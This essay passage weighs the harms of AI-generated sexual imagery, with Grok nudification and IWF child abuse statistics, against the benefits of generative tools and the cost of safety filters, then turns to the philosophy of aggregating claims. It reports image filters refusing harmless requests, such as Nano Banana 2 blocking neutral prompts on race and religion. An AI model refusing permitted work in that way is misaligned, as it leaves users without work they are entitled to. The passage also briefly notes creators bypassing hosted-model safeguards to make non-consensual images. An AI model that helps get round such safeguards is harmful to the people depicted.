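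The earlier sample from AI Forensics shows where the difference arises. Bouchaud reports that 94% of the images showed a person, and that 74% of those showed women. Of the images with people in minimal clothing, 81% showed women. At these rates, 1,000 images of people would include 740 of women and 260 of men. Minimal clothing appears in 55% of images of people, which would be 550 images, about 446 of women and 104 of men. So about 60% of the women and 40% of the men would be in minimal clothing, a relative risk of 1.5.

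The ratio of 1.5 is much lower than 4.2 because it compares only people Grok had already made a picture of. Women were about 2.8 times as likely as men to be in a picture, again assuming equal numbers in the population. Multiplying 2.8 by 1.5 gives roughly the Delft figure. Most of the difference between women and men came from whose pictures users chose to make, and less from what they then asked for. A developer that tested only how Grok treats uploaded photographs would measure the 1.5 but miss the larger difference in whose pictures users choose to make.

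Relative risk depends on what researchers count, and can even reverse. AI Forensics puts women at 90% of the victims of image-based sexual abuse, which would make their risk nine times that of men. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, the overall gap between women and men almost vanished, and men were more likely than women to report being victims of altered images. But people can report only the images they know about, so for synthetic images, image counts are probably the better guide to who is targeted. The survey still shows that many men are victims.

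The pattern among children also depends on the type of abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed. In the first half of 2026, girls appeared in 98% of the AI-generated images for which it recorded age and gender, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). Boys are the main victims of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more. They account for 95% of the cases that British under-18s report to the IWF's removal service, according to *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. Both patterns would be lost in a policy that refers only to "children", and most sextortion victims would be left out if the policy covered only girls.

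A developer needs to know the absolute number of victims and the loss to each, as well as the relative risk to the group, because a high relative risk alone does not make a harm important. If a harm affects one in a hundred million people outside a group and ten in a hundred million inside it, the relative risk is ten, but hardly anyone is affected.

### Percentage rises from a tiny base

In January 2026 the IWF announced that AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse had risen by 26,362% in a year. *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels* (2026) gives the raw counts as 13 videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The percentage is correct, but it is very sensitive to the small 2024 count. With the same 2025 count, the rise would have been about 24,500% if analysts had found one more video in 2024, and about 13,100% if they had found 13 more.

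The IWF later raised its count for 2025 by three videos, to 3,443. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) therefore gives the increase as 26,385%, which is 23 percentage points higher than the earlier figure.

Other figures from the same organisation for the same year show very different growth. Reports that contained realistic AI material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The combined number of AI-generated images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to Jacques (2026) in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. All confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material, with or without AI involvement, rose by about 7%, based on figures in The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

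These numbers are compatible. Videos increased by more than 3,400 while the total for images and videos increased by only about 1,000, so the IWF must have found fewer still images. Part of the change in 2025 was a move from still images to video as the tools improved. That move is not reassuring, because the IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos. But "thousands of videos where there had been almost none" describes the change better than a five-figure percentage.

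Percentages can also understate growth. The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. But the 40% figure compares six months with twelve. The IWF found about 2.8 times as many images per month as in 2025.

All these counts include only what analysts found, which depends partly on where they looked and how many people reported material. Many of the images also show children who do not exist. Reports to the IWF's removal service from children seeking help with sexual images of themselves that they believe someone faked or altered are a closer measure of real victims. The service had received 420 such reports by early October 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). This count is also incomplete because it leaves out children who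 never learn of an image or don't tell anyone about it.

### Whether a group can have a claim of its own

Suppose two image models lead to the same number of sexual images, and the images do equal harm to the people in them. One model's victims are a random cross-section of the public, while the other's are all women. Many people would think it worse to release the model that harms only women, even though the individual losses are the same. They might say this is because the release also harms women as a group.

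The main argument for this view is that the harm extends to women who never appear in any of the pictures. A woman who sees what users do to others knows that they could do it to her, and would do it because she is a woman. She may stop posting photographs, keep out of arguments or decide not to stand for office. Bouchaud found that 95% of messages to Grok on X were replies to other posts, and nearly all of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. Any woman who posted a photograph could find a sexualised version directly beneath it, where her own followers would see it. The targets included women in politics, such as Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. If such treatment keeps women out of politics, it also harms the public.

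It is plausible that Grok silenced women in this way even if they were never depicted, but no one has measured how many. The studies of Grok examined images and requests, not changes in women's behavior. McGlynn and colleagues documented withdrawal from social media, but among people who had been victims themselves. Researchers could compare how often women and men posted photographs on X before and after December 31, which would at least show whether many women began posting fewer.

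Someone who thinks that only individuals have claims can accept all of this and still reject the idea of a group claim. A claim is what a person can ask of a decision-maker, and it is stronger the more she stands to lose and the worse off she would be. On this view, a group has no claims because it has no life of its own that can go well or badly. If a woman is afraid or gives up a public role, she is the one harmed. The argument from silencing then shows that a release can harm many more people than appear in the pictures, but not that women as a group are a further victim.

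A loss that many people cause together can still fall on individuals. Defenders of group claims can argue that some losses cannot be divided into losses to individuals. If ten thousand women leave a political forum, its discussions may no longer include women's views at all, although no single departure made much difference. Women's standing as equals seems to work in the same way, since it depends on how people treat women in general. But each woman who stays in the forum has fewer allies, and each woman outside it has less influence over what it decides.

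A better example of a group claim may be that of a community whose language dies out because its speakers' children grow up happily speaking another. Perhaps no individual is worse off, yet something bad seems to have happened to the community. Women are not a community of that kind, because they have no shared institutions that could disappear while every woman did well. It is also hard to describe a harm to women as a group that leaves each woman unaffected. One can therefore believe that peoples or religious communities have claims of their own without believing that women as a group do.

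Group claims would also cause practical problems. A developer that counted each victim's loss, and then added a harm to women as a group made up of those same losses, would count the losses twice. Developers would also have to decide who speaks for women, even though women disagree about sexual imagery. Some women make and sell sexual images of themselves, and a developer could invoke the dignity of women as a group to stop them.

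Belonging to a group can still change how much an individual loses. AI Forensics gives the example of a picture edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab. A classifier that detects underwear and swimwear would not flag the picture, though the edit may be a serious violation for her. The loss is hers as an individual, but nobody could judge how serious it is without knowing what the hijab means to her and to the people around her. Developers therefore need to consult the groups that a model is likely to affect, even if they count only individual losses.

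Counting fear as an individual loss may add less to the case against release than those who stress it would like. Most women probably worry only mildly that someone might misuse their photographs, and that worry is spread over millions of people, much like the benefits of an image editor. A developer that refuses to let millions of small conveniences outweigh one woman's abuse cannot easily count millions of small worries against release without explaining why it treats the two differently. But a woman who gives up a candidacy or a career out of fear suffers a serious loss, and she has a strong claim even if nobody ever makes a picture of her.

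## The benefits on the other side and what safeguards cost

Most people use generative models for ordinary tasks. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,908 American users in March of that year. About 84% used AI tools to look for information, 55% for practical guidance, 54% for writing and 36% for multimedia. Image and video models let someone who can't draw or film illustrate a story or design a game character. Most users pay little or nothing, so sales figures leave out most of the benefit.

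### What people would want in return for giving up AI

Economists define consumer surplus as the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what she actually pays. For a free product, they can estimate it by asking how much money she would want in return for going without it. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) explored this method for free digital goods by putting such choices to large numbers of people online.

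Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each respondent whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in exchange for one sum, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate how many users would keep their tools at any given price. The median value was $11.48, meaning that half of users would give up their tools for that sum. The mean, with every value capped at $500, was $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates it at $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown, while the average value to each had fallen slightly.

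The gap between the mean and the median shows that this benefit is less evenly spread than the phrase "diffuse benefit" suggests. The half of users who value the tools least account for less than 5% of the total, while the roughly 12% of respondents who refused even $500 account for nearly half. Some of them may depend on AI for their living, and others may not have taken the offer seriously because it was hypothetical.

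The estimate is also a poor guide to the value of any single model, because the question was about losing every AI tool. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, so most could turn to another if they lost one. The estimate also doesn't show what image generation is worth, because the survey had no separate question about image tools. The researchers did find that, after accounting for other uses, people who used AI for multimedia did not value AI significantly more than people who didn't.

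Finally, the estimate counts users' gains without subtracting the harm they do to others. If a man who uses AI to make fake nude images of his colleagues would want $200 a month to stop using it, the estimate adds his $200 to the surplus and deducts nothing for his colleagues' losses. Men also valued the tools about $9 a month more at the median than otherwise similar women did. Women, who bear most of the harm from sexual images, may therefore get somewhat less of the benefit.

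### What open weights add

The survey probably misses much of the benefit of open-weight models, because a researcher or small company that builds on published weights would hardly think of those weights when asked about giving up ChatGPT. Tse and colleagues divide that benefit into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a spread of power beyond a few companies and countries.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of over 45 specialists in San Francisco, describes benefits of publishing models. Some hosted models don't provide the probability scores that researchers need to compute certain standard accuracy measures. A business that runs its own copy of a model can choose its own filters, and no provider can change the model without warning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that minority-language groups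 can fine-tune a published model on their own texts for far less than it costs to train one from scratch.

These benefits are plausible, but François and colleagues don't estimate their size, and several members of the group work for companies that publish or distribute open models, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. François and colleagues also quote a US government agency's view that most security experts think publishing dual-use hacking tools helps defenders more than attackers. The comparison fits sexual images poorly because defenders can use a published hacking tool to find and repair weaknesses, while a woman whose photograph is online has nothing to repair.

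Few of the benefits of publishing a model's weights require the model to be able to make sexual images of real people. Helping a team adapt a model to its own language, or a law firm keep clients' papers on its own machines, is a good reason to publish weights, but these users lose little if the developer has removed pornography from the training data.

### The whole model and the part a safeguard removes

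A model's total benefit to users counts in favor of releasing it only if the alternative is not releasing it at all. If the developer could release the same model with a safeguard, users would keep most of that benefit, and only the part they would lose counts in favor of releasing the model without the safeguard.

Let *V* be the model's value to users without the safeguard and *V*ₛ its value with it. Let *H* and *H*ₛ be the harm in the same two cases. If one is willing to compare such sums at all, the safeguard is worth adding when

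*H* − *H*ₛ > (*V* − *V*ₛ) + the cost of building and running it.

Suppose ten million people use a photo editor and each values it at $10 a month, or $100 million in total. A filter that blocks nudification also refuses some innocent edits, such as removing a coat from a holiday picture, which lowers the editor's value by 2%. The filter therefore costs users $2 million a month, and a developer that weighed the full $100 million against the victims' losses would overstate the cost of protecting them by a factor of fifty. Likewise, if the filter stops 60% of abusive images, only the harm from those images counts in its favour.

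The model's whole value to users matters when withholding it is the only protection available, though the developer should subtract whatever users would get from the next best tool. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) write in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* that it is technically impossible to prevent abusive sexual images while still allowing consensual ones, or any images of people. On that view, withholding the model would be the only option if a safeguard had to stop every abusive image. But a filter that stops only some of them still prevents harm, so a developer should consider one before choosing between releasing the model without a filter and withholding it.

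Choice experiments could also measure how much users lose from a safeguard, for example by asking users of an image model how much money they would want to accept a version that refuses to generate nudity. The average answer would not show how the loss is distributed. A loss of $2 million among ten million users averages 20 cents each, whether every user loses 20 cents or 20,000 users lose $100 each and the rest lose nothing.

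### How a filter for sexual images removed women

OpenAI found an uneven burden of this kind when it prepared the training data for DALL-E 2 in 2022. It built classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and set them to catch nearly all such images even if they also removed many harmless ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company could train the model on more material later, but would struggle to remove what it had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

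The filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. When OpenAI prompted models for "a ceo", the one trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, and the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested two causes: the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been more likely to label a picture of a woman as sexual.

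To correct this, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filters had made rarer. For example, if a filter removes three quarters of the dog photographs and half of the cat photographs from an evenly split collection, counting each remaining dog photograph twice restores the balance. OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate how much rarer each kind of image had become, and used those estimates to set the weights. Afterwards, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values.

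For its next model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this provided more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. The first filter therefore did disadvantage women, but OpenAI could largely avoid the problem once it had checked for it.

### Harmless requests that filters refuse

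Filters that run while people use a model also make mistakes. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave image generators 1,800 harmless prompts that looked risky, such as one for fireworks destroying buildings in the video game Minecraft, and 1,785 harmful ones. The systems that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the systems ranked in the same order on both tests). The researchers selected prompts that were likely to be refused, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The models they tested are also now old.

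A developer can reduce a safety filter's false alarms without making it miss more harmful content. When OpenAI improved the filter that checks DALL-E 3's pictures for sexual content, the false alarm rate on one test set fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. On another set, the share of sexual images that the filter caught rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. The gains came mainly from adjusting the training settings and correcting mislabelled training examples.

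Newer systems differ widely in how much they refuse. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests drawn from research on stereotypes, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 failed on 44% of the requests about race and 30% of those about religion, and it repeatedly refused a neutral request about the social environment for women in Bangladesh. A difference this large suggests that much of the blocking was unnecessary, although a low refusal rate could also mean that a model accepts requests it should reject.

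People whose bodies, relationships or cultures are more likely to be flagged by a filter bear more of this burden. In Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues' *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), one artist asked DALL-E 3 for images of "intimacy" 24 times and was refused five times. The artist laid the results over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest and left gaps for the refusals. One person's experience with one word doesn't establish how often filters block gay subjects. *CuRe* (2025) used a larger set of prompts about under-represented cultures. DALL-E 3 produced images for 97.6% of the prompts about food but only 33.5% of those about people. It may refuse prompts about people from any culture this often, but it still refused most requests for pictures of people from these communities.

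There is less evidence about health and sex education. When OpenAI tested DALL-E 3, it treated nudity in a medical context as a harmful output, a rule that could also block images for a leaflet on breast examination. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Before generative AI, US authorities used obscenity rules to keep material thought to encourage homosexuality out of AIDS education, as Mink and colleagues describe.

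Filters can also fail a group by refusing too little. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) calls unequal refusal rates across groups "refusal bias". If a filter blocks sexualised pictures of girls of one race less often than pictures of girls of another, it protects the first group less. A developer therefore needs to measure refusal rates for each group, on both harmful and harmless requests.

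Even an accurate filter may refuse more harmless requests than abusive ones, because abuse is rare. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that, in tests for sexual content involving a real person's likeness, the safeguards on a video generator the company has since withdrawn stopped 98.4% of unsafe videos and let through 97.6% of harmless ones. Suppose 1% of 100,000 similar requests were abusive. At those rates, the filter would stop 984 of the 1,000 abusive requests and 2,376 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Those harmless refusals may be acceptable, since a refused user can usually rephrase the request or use another tool, but users can't judge that if a developer publishes only one of the two error rates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the stronger of two new models showed users an unsafe image in response to 0.52% of prompts designed to elicit sexual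 content, but it doesn't report how often harmless requests were refused.

### The case for consensual sexual material

Tests of over-blocking usually leave out adults who want sexual material that harms nobody. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, class explicit images as harmful, so refusing an adult an erotic drawing doesn't count as a mistake. Commercial video tools also block nudity and sexual acts, according to *World Simulator* (2026), an art project about queer erotica. The artists take no position on whether models should include explicit content, but find it ironic that companies promise to simulate the world with models that leave out sex.

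Demand for such material is considerable. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that over a quarter of the prompts asking for fiction were sexually explicit, and describes this as an underestimate. To learn why people make AI sexual content, Mink and colleagues interviewed 28 creators in 13 countries between April and August 2025. Most came from online communities that forbid non-consensual images.

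Many people who used generative models for sexual content wanted something that existing pornography didn't offer. One had spent months looking for material that matched a particular interest. Another was questioning their gender and role-played with a chatbot as a girl, in everyday and sexual situations. A disabled artist who had relied on volunteers to carry out their ideas could now work alone, and made art about sexuality and disability. Others enjoyed the technical challenge, earned money or found friends. Some ran models on their own computers for privacy, which matters especially to people with stigmatised interests or in places with strict laws.

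These accounts show that a ban on sexual content can deprive some people of more than a moment's amusement, but not how many people. Mink and colleagues mainly reached enthusiasts, who had reason to describe their hobby favourably. Many users could fall back on written erotica, ordinary pornography or a commissioned drawing, although a substitute may be expensive or less private. These tools can also harm their users. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes how chatbots let people explore desires they might otherwise suppress, but also how getting exactly what they ask for can reinforce compulsive use.

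The argument from free expression doesn't depend on how much each user would pay. In the American "Porn Wars" of the 1980s and 1990s, some feminists argued that pornography encouraged violence against women and exploited those who appeared in it. Others replied that censorship would harm women and queer people and drive production underground. US law came to protect most sexual material involving adults unless it is obscene. Mink and colleagues find that research has not shown pornography to cause sexually violent beliefs or behaviour, though its effects vary from person to person.

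A company that declines to make erotica restricts expression less than a government ban would, because people remain free to write or draw their own. The free-expression objection is stronger when a few companies control the tools most people use and all of them refuse. Mink and colleagues also warn that broad bans can backfire by pushing people who make harmless material into online spaces where abuse is common.

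Material that depicts no real person can still affect other people. Developers trained many of these models on sexual images taken from the internet without the consent of the people shown, and sex workers may lose income to the material the models generate. But these objections concern training data and pay, so they would call for different remedies from a filter against nudification.

### The same capability for consensual and abusive images

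Three of the 28 creators disclosed that they had also made non-consensual images. They used nudification services and face-swapping tools, along with techniques common among the other creators, such as bypassing the safeguards on hosted models and fine-tuning open ones. One said that 25 to 50 pictures of a person were enough to train a model to reproduce her likeness. Creators use the same method to keep an invented character's appearance consistent across pictures.

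When a nude is generated from a photograph, a filter cannot tell from the image whether the woman in it made the picture herself, agreed to it or knows nothing about it, because the result may look the same in each case. It is also hard to tell whether a generated figure depicts a real person. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers images of identifiable people, but Mink and colleagues note that no technical standard exists for deciding when a generated figure is identifiable.

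Developers can avoid part of this problem by restricting real likenesses but not invented characters. One interviewee had built a tool that makes sexual images from text. Its users' most requested feature was undressing people in uploaded photographs, but the developer refused to add it and did not allow photo uploads. Users could still make erotic pictures of invented characters, though not of themselves. Two sex workers in the study wanted AI pictures of themselves, one to avoid paying a photographer and the other to fill gaps on social media, and a rule against real likenesses would prevent both uses.

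Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, and it applied extra nudity filters to videos of those who had. A company could in principle allow adult content with a similar consent check, so that people could make sexual images of themselves but not of others. It would have to prevent impersonation, let people withdraw their consent and keep a sensitive record of who had made what.

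All these arrangements require a hosted model, because nobody can check for consent once users run published weights on their own machines. Removing the model's ability to produce sexual content before publication makes abuse harder, but it also takes that ability from people who use it privately and harm nobody. For someone who would be in danger if others learned of their sexuality, a model on their own computer may be the only safe one, though the same privacy also protects a man making sexual pictures of his colleague.

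## Whether many small benefits can outweigh a grave harm to a few

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a well-known example of this problem in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to switch off the transmitter for 15 minutes, interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. If it waits an hour for the match to end, his injury will not get worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks the station must free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

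Most people would probably agree, yet in other cases they decide by how many people are affected. If rescuers could spare either Jones or a thousand other people the same shocks, most would think the numbers mattered.

Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) distinguishes three positions. Under full aggregation, which he calls pure aggregation, every claim counts and enough small ones outweigh any large one, so the station should wait if there are enough viewers. Under anti-aggregation, one should always satisfy the strongest individual claim, regardless of the numbers. Under limited aggregation, weaker claims can add up against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength.

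Limited aggregation fits many people's judgements best. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% said that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one life, but that preventing any number of headaches could not. Another 31% said neither could, and only 4% said both could. Voorhoeve warns that people with an interest in the question were probably over-represented. The majority's combination of judgements may also be inconsistent, and critics of limited aggregation try to show that it is.

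### Refusing to add claims together

Scanlon's wider theory, contractualism, gives a reason not to add up the viewers' losses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong on this theory if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf. A viewer can complain of missing 15 minutes of football, and Jones of another hour of agony. No viewer can add the other viewers' disappointment to her own, because it does not happen to her. Jones's complaint is therefore compared with each viewer's separately, and it is always stronger.

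The same reasoning gives strange results when the harms are equal. Suppose a lifeguard can reach a rock with five stranded swimmers or a rock with one, and everyone left behind will drown. Each swimmer has the same complaint, so by this reasoning the lifeguard might as well toss a coin. Henning (2023) notes that some critics of aggregation deny that we must save the greater number. Many contractualists instead treat the extra swimmers as a tie-breaker. The lone swimmer's claim balances that of one of the five, leaving four unbalanced claims in favor of saving the larger group.

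A tie-breaker does not help when the claims are slightly unequal. The philosopher Derek Parfit's work suggests a choice between sparing one person a hundred years of agony and sparing a million people a hundred years less a day each. The one person has the strongest complaint, but it is hard to believe that her one extra day matters more than almost a century for each of a million people. Tomlin similarly considers anti-aggregation the least plausible of the three positions because it would have us save one life even if a billion people became paralysed as a result.

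### The case for adding everything

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one death. The argument has three premises:

1. Some harm short of death, such as severe mutilation, is worse than one death if enough people suffer it.
2. From there down to a mild headache, enough cases of a slightly smaller harm are always worse than one case of the next larger harm. Many sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, for example, and many headaches are worse than one sprained ankle.
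3. "Worse than" is transitive: if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

Each step down the scale of harms multiplies the number of people affected, and the last step is headaches. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, must then accept that killing an innocent person could be permissible if it prevented enough headaches.

Someone could reject the first premise by treating death as worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross asks whether such a person really thinks one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe. The second premise is also hard to deny, because anyone who denies it must find a harm that outweighs any number of only slightly smaller ones.

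The third premise has met more serious opposition. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues against it with a series of lives in which pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long at each step. The series begins with two years of torture and ends with a sore fingertip that lasts for millions of years. Each life seems worse than the one before, yet the last seems better than the first. Norcross replies that nobody can picture a life that long. Two years of torture in a life of 32 million years is proportionally the same as 2.6 minutes in a life of 80 years. His reply also gives a reason to distrust quick judgements about huge numbers of television viewers or software users.

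One can also accept all three premises about which outcomes are worse but deny that they determine what to do. Tomlin points out that even a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, can make circular choices. Suppose A is a better choice than B for a prize and B is a better choice than C, but C would be miserable about losing specifically to A. The utilitarian might then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because the value of choosing a candidate depends partly on who loses.

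Norcross also argues from road policy. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives, and he describes the downside as mere inconvenience to many people. Most Americans do not think it wrong to allow faster driving, so they seem to accept that convenience for many can outweigh the deaths of a few. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), he argues for the same conclusion from the small risks of death that people tolerate.

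Norcross considers eight differences between the two cases and finds none sufficient to distinguish them morally. Nobody can name the victims of higher speed limits, but a law to execute two people at random would be no better than one that named them. Most victims benefit from fast roads and choose to travel on them, but others are children, pedestrians or people who die from air pollution.

The most natural objection is that letting people drive fast is not killing anyone, whereas the headache case involves killing. Norcross answers that even if killing might be ten times as bad as letting someone die, it would then take only ten times as much convenience to justify it. To block the argument completely, killing one person would have to be worse than letting everyone die, which he finds absurd. The headache case also remains troubling without a killing. If a man on his way to cure a town's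 headaches passes a drowning baby and will miss his train if he rescues her, few people would say he may leave her, however large the town.

Opponents can still question whether speed limits trade lives only for convenience. Voorhoeve makes a similar point about treating colds: a few untreated colds turn into dangerous lung infections, so treating colds across a large population prevents some serious harm. Slower roads might likewise delay urgent medical care or cause some people to lose their jobs. But this reply depends on the facts, and a slightly lower limit with exemptions for ambulances might save lives while sacrificing very little except time. Norcross's argument therefore challenges anyone who rejects full aggregation but accepts ordinary road policy, unless the policy is justified because everyone faces only a small risk.

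### Extra weight for people who are worse off

Full aggregation does not have to treat all gains alike. A prioritarian gives more weight to a gain the worse off its recipient is. If *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the levels of well-being of *n* people, the value of an outcome is

*W* = *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ),

where *g* always rises with well-being but rises more slowly at higher levels. A utilitarian would add up the *w* values themselves.

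Suppose that if the station waits, Jones's well-being falls from 100 to 1 and each viewer's rises from 100 to 101. A utilitarian counts a loss of 99 for Jones and a gain of 1 for each viewer, so 100 viewers are enough to outweigh him. Now let *g* be the square root. Jones's loss becomes 10 − 1 = 9, and each viewer's gain becomes √101 − √100, or about 0.05, so it takes 181 viewers to outweigh him.

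A more sharply curved function would raise the number further, but it would still be finite. In general, the viewers outweigh Jones when there are more of them than

(*g*(100) − *g*(1)) ÷ (*g*(101) − *g*(100)).

A prioritarian gives each small gain a small but positive value. Enough small gains can therefore outweigh a grave loss, and prioritarian weights change only how many it takes.

One could avoid this result by capping the total value of preventing headaches below the value of saving a life. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, objects that if every kind of harm has such a cap, then once enough people are being saved from severe disability, saving one more hardly matters. It would then be better to prevent a single headache than to save that additional person from disability.

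Prioritarian weights may still explain some of the judgements that people take as evidence against aggregation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from Parfit. In the first, Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face ten days each. Most people would spare Blue her 100 days rather than spare each of the others ten. In the second, everyone faces 100 days, and the choice is between sparing Blue all of hers and sparing everyone ten. Parfit thinks it clearly wrong to help only Blue. The others stand to gain ten days each in both cases, so the difference is how badly off they would be without help.

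Prioritarian weighting may do little for some victims of sexual images made with a model. A famous actor may be better off overall than many of the model's users, even after someone makes such images of her. Her complaint comes mostly from the size of her loss, which a prioritarian would count but give less weight because she is well off.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, gives limited aggregation a precise form, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five steps:

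1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two people's claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

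Voorhoeve tests whether a weaker claim is strong enough to count against a stronger one by asking whether the person with the weaker claim could permissibly put her own interest first. Morality lets people favour their own interests up to a point. A woman who can either save herself from paraplegia or save a stranger's life may save herself, so a claim to avoid paraplegia is relevant to a claim to avoid death. She may not let the stranger die to spare herself a headache, so a claim to avoid a headache is irrelevant. By this test, no viewer could permissibly leave Jones to the shocks to keep watching, so the station should ignore the viewers' claims even if there are a billion of them.

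The test is meant to respect two ways of treating people as equals: adding up their claims, which gives everyone's well-being the same importance, and comparing claims one at a time, which treats each life as separate. Voorhoeve adds up claims only where people on both sides could reasonably press their own. If a viewer could not justify putting her own claim ahead of Jones's, no one else needs to press it on her behalf.

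Voorhoeve finds some support for this view in the public's reaction to a decision in Oregon. In 1990, officials there ranked treatments for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by cost-effectiveness, and placed capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis. The public was outraged. That reaction fits limited aggregation, but anti-aggregation would also condemn the ranking, so the outrage is stronger evidence against full aggregation than for Voorhoeve's alternative.

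Critics object that on his view, an option nobody takes can change which of the others is right. Suppose a doctor can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, and the billion lost fingers outweigh the paraplegia. If the doctor could instead save one person from death, the view implies that the lost fingers no longer count and the doctor should prevent the paraplegia, even though that person dies whichever of the two groups the doctor saves.

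Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. Someone with a spare room may decline to take in an asylum seeker because living alone is more comfortable. If a friend she has promised to host then asks to stay, she may no longer live alone, though she may still take in the asylum seeker instead of him. The promise rules out living alone even if she does not keep it. The comparison shows that such a pattern of choices need not be irrational. But Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's view requires cyclical choices and that he has not solved the problems they create.

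### When each side has strong and weak claims

In the examples so far, everyone in a group faces the same kind of harm. Tomlin shows that Voorhoeve's fourth step is unclear when a group contains people with claims of different strengths. The step could require comparing each claim with the strongest claim in the other group, or with the strongest claim in either group. He argues that both readings lead to unacceptable results.

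Suppose preventing a death counts for 99, preventing a severe impairment for 10 and preventing a mild impairment for 1.1. A mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to death. Tomlin's Case 4 starts with one dying person in group A and ten people facing severe impairment in group B. Rescuers can save only one group, and they should save B because preventing its ten impairments counts for 100, while preventing the death in A counts for 99.

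Ten people facing mild impairment now join each group. If the rescuers compare each claim with the strongest claim in the other group, the ten who joined A count, because the worst anyone in B faces is severe impairment, but the ten who joined B do not, because someone in A faces death. Group A now has 99 + 11 = 110 and B still has 100, so the rescuers should switch to A, even though the same ten claims were added to both sides.

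In a variant, one person with a mild impairment joins A and a billion such people join B. The newcomer raises A to 100.1, while the billion count for nothing, so the rescuers should again switch to A.

Comparing every claim with the strongest one overall avoids this problem but creates another, because discovering that a rescue would also save a life can make it less worthwhile. For example, a lifeboat is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment instead of ten from severe impairment, because the mild impairments have a total weight of 110 and the severe ones 100. The crew then learns that one of the 100 is dying. The mild impairments are too minor to count alongside a death, so only the death, with a weight of 99, counts in favor of saving the 100. The severe impairments still count and total 100, so the crew should turn back and save the other group.

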